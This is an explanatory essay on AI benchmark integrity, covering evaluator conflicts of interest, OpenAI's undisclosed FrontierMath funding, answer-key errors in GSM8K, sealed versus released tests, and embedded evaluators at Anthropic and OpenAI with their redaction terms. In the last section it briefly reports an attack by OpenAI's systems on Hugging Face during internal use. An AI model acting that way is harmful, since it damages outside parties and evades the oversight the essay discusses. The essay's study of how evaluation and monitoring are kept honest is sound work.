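*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to developers and rank those developers' models on private tests. OpenAI and Cohere, for example, were Scale AI's customers while it ranked their models. Such a company has a financial reason to choose questions that suit a client's model, and outsiders who can't see the questions would find it very hard to tell if it did. Scale AI's rule against testing developers who have already received the questions doesn't address this incentive. Bansal and Maini give no evidence that any company has slanted a test.

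They also argue that a company can favour its clients without meaning to. If the same experts write example answers for a client's training data and later grade the models, the client's model will tend to get higher marks from them than from other people, because it has learned to write the way those experts like.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with AI models in place of people. GPT-4o played the experts at one imaginary company, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those at another. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, and had both answer 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred model A's answer 50.7% of the time, but Claude preferred it only 39.1% of the time. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, model A was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points behind with Claude.

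The two judges disagreed in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment can't show which of them was biased. Model B may have been better, so Claude's verdict could be the more accurate one. Human experts at rival companies might also have more similar tastes than two AI models do. The problem affects only tests that rely on a grader's judgement. If software checks the answers, a company can still slant the choice of questions, but its experts' taste in prose doesn't affect the scores.

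Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties and separate the two sides of their business, as banks must. Readers of the statement would know to be careful, but not how much to adjust a score. Having one group write training data and another grade models would address the bias in the experiment more directly.

### FrontierMath

A benchmark can also be secret from everyone except one of the developers it ranks. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but readers learned this only gradually.

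| Date | What readers could know |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI had built a test from unpublished problems. Its paper didn't mention OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. A revised version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its support |
| January 2025 | Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions |
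| April 2025 | Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 itself and got about 10% |

The details came out in January after a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

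Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. The drop from 25% to 10% isn't evidence that it did, because Epoch AI tested a different version of o3, probably with less computing time, on a different selection of problems. But even without training on the test, OpenAI could have used it in ways its competitors couldn't, such as trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scored best, or seeing which branches of mathematics needed more work.

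Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This was a reasonable response, but 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage from having the solutions. If a model's true score is 25%, its score on the 50 would have to be about 13 points below its score on the other 250 for the difference to be statistically significant. OpenAI could also, in principle, hire mathematicians to solve the 50.

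OpenAI's undisclosed access to FrontierMath was more serious because the benchmark was secret. If it had been public, every developer would have had the same access, and readers would have known to allow for it.

### Errors in the answer key

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can make mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder for others to find. GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics questions, had 1,319 test questions. In 2025 Vendrow and colleagues at MIT published a corrected version, *GSM8K-Platinum*. They ran several leading models on the test and checked by hand the 219 questions where at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They removed 110 as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, corrected the answers to 10 and found nothing wrong with the other 99.

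The corrections separated two models that had looked equal.

| Model | Errors on GSM8K (1,319 questions) | Errors on GSM8K-Platinum (1,209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 45 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45 | 17 |

Claude and Llama both scored 96.6% on the original test, with 45 apparent errors each. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the questions behind at least 43 of Claude's errors and at least 28 of Llama's. The remaining difference, 2 errors for Claude and 17 for Llama, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

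Llama's answers had evidently matched the official answers to faulty questions more often than Claude's had. Llama might have guessed the intended meaning of ambiguous questions, or the official answers might have been in its training data. In either case, the faulty questions hid a real difference between the models when both were close to a perfect score. When strong models make very few mistakes, a small number of faulty questions can account for most of their apparent errors.

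In a sealed test, the evaluator could have found these faults in the same way, since it has the questions, the answer key and several models' answers. But an evaluator that has just published a ranking has little reason to look, because it gains little from discovering that 9% of its questions were bad. A developer whose model lost marks on those questions couldn't complain about them, because it wouldn't know what they were. GSM8K is public, so Vendrow and colleagues, who had no part in writing it, could correct it without anyone's permission.

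But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it quickly. GSM8K came out in 2021, so its faults remained through more than three years of heavy use. The method also misses any question where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

Truong and colleagues reply to the objection about trust by proposing to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design, as the College Board does with the SAT. The content includes the questions and answers. The design covers the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that scores measure it. A reader of the published design could see, for example, that a "reasoning" test consisted mostly of programming problems, or that nobody had checked whether its scores predicted anything.

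Their account is inconsistent about scoring rules. It first treats the rules for marking answers and combining scores as content that should stay private, but its conclusion lists scoring methods among the things to publish. Hiding the rules makes them harder for developers to exploit, but it also lets the evaluator change them after seeing the results, unless it has preregistered them or published a hash of them. For most tests, publishing the rule for combining scores seems safer, because a developer can't do much with it if the questions are secret.

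Publishing only the design of GSM8K would not have exposed its faults. A description of the test as a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers would have been accurate even though some answers were wrong. To find such faults, somebody other than the evaluator has to read actual questions.

An outside auditor could check a sealed test under a confidentiality agreement, without reading all of it. In a random sample of 100 questions from GSM8K, an auditor would expect to find about nine faulty ones. If a careful auditor found none in a random sample of 100 questions from a sealed test, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the test's questions were faulty. The auditor should choose the sample, because an evaluator could otherwise hand over its best questions. However, an audit shows part of the test to more people, who could leak it. Someone must also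 pay the auditor, which can create a new conflict of interest.

### Releasing the questions after scoring

Cruz and Aji's Olympiad would go further and publish everything within a few weeks of the results. Anyone, including the developers who lost marks, could then do what Vendrow and colleagues did. This answers the objection more fully than an audit does, because readers would have to trust the evaluator only until the release. But corrections would come after people had seen the ranking, and possibly after buyers had acted on it.

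The evaluator would also have to replace the questions. At the illustrative price of $200 each used earlier, 400 new questions would cost $80,000 a round. Problems at the level of FrontierMath would cost much more, and there may not be enough mathematicians willing to write them.

An evaluator that tests closed models through endpoints loses less than this by releasing its questions. Every developer in the round has already received the questions and may have logged them, so a careful evaluator would have to replace them for those developers anyway. Release makes the questions unusable only for developers that have not yet taken the test. An evaluator such as NIST would lose much more, because it runs face recognition software on its own machines and can keep using the same photographs for years if they stay sealed.

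A sensible compromise would be for an evaluator with 400 questions to publish 100 of them after each round. Replacing those would cost $20,000, at $200 each. A random draw that the evaluator doesn't control should select the questions, so that it can't publish only its best ones. If 5% of the questions were faulty, readers would find about five in the sample and have reason to distrust the rest.

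Evaluators can also keep a reserve of questions that no model has seen, like the one MLCommons used in the Gemini pilot. If someone claims that the main test leaked, a different team can run the reserve and compare the scores. A reserve is less useful for finding mistakes in the test, because the same people probably wrote both sets of questions and misunderstood the same things.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing views. Some researchers want everything public from the start and would deal with contamination by constantly adding questions. Others think secrecy has to come before reproducibility because models can memorise almost anything. Releasing the test after scoring gives both sides much of what they want, if the evaluator can afford it.

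### Can an evaluator afford to publish bad news?

Even with these checks, an evaluator must be willing to report a bad result. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices. Its more than 100 signatories call for evaluators that no developer owns, that have no other significant business with the developer, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They also ask for full editorial control, time limits on redaction, protection from retaliation and access equal to that of senior employees.

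The arrangements companies announced that autumn meet only some of these conditions. In October, Anthropic began giving six staff of the non-profit METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

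OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of Transluce's own agreement.

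| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it can examine | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; six staff for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
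| METR | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits; OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay apply |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These terms are better than those of a year earlier. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval before any publication and made their own terms confidential. Transluce can now publish its terms, list the requests for access that OpenAI refused, and say whether redactions affected its conclusions. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But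 a contract that allows delays still makes it hard for an evaluator to promise a publication date in advance, which was one of the most useful parts of preregistration.

Payment arrangements vary. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, regardless of their findings, and some declined. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. That looks like the kind of business relationship the open letter rules out. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source exists yet.

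A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence an evaluator who hopes to be hired again. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar point about access, arguing that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, doesn't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. He also says that its checks miss recent employment at the developer and pending job offers. Because his main example is an invented story about two dolls, it shows that the standard has loopholes but not that any evaluator has used them. The worry is still plausible because an embedded evaluator can't work without the developer's permission.

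A developer has less of this power over a sealed test of a released model. The evaluator can usually buy access to the endpoint like any other customer, so it doesn't need an invitation that the developer could withdraw if it disliked the score. The evaluator loses this advantage if it wants to test a model before release or load its weights into an enclave.

### Why access isn't evidence

Embedded evaluation, like a sealed test, has an independent administrator, but it differs in almost every other respect. The evaluators may study many versions of a model while it is still changing, and choose what to examine next based on what they have found. Their results are mostly judgements based on documents, experiments and interviews, and another team could not easily repeat them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws the key distinction in its title. An announcement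 that evaluators have been given access does not show the public whether the models are safe.

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training runs and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

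Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. But its readers have to rely on its judgement even more than readers of a sealed test do, because an evaluator can make a sealed test checkable by releasing the questions, while Anthropic may never release the evidence it redacted.

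Access can also be narrower than announced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

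By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If they are right, a report of "no problem found" would apply only to that part of the training.

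### What access can find that a score can't

There is nevertheless a good case for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some of the most serious risks. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do harm in that time. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in 2026. The problem arose well before the final version existed, so even a perfect sealed test of that version could not have prevented the attack.

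Apollo also points out that safety depends on what surrounds a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. No set of questions asked of the model can measure these things. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is an embedded evaluator.

Anthropic stated in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, which METR read, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. A sealed test of Anthropic's models could not have revealed the difference between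 the two versions.

Evaluators with inside access can sometimes get a company to correct its claims. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the updated review.

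Inside access could also make sealed scores more trustworthy. After the test, an embedded evaluator could search the developer's training data for the sealed questions, check the logs to see who had opened them, and confirm that the endpoint had run the frozen model throughout. An outside evaluator running a sealed test currently has to take most of this on trust. These checks would require far less access than employees have, so developers might agree to them more readily.
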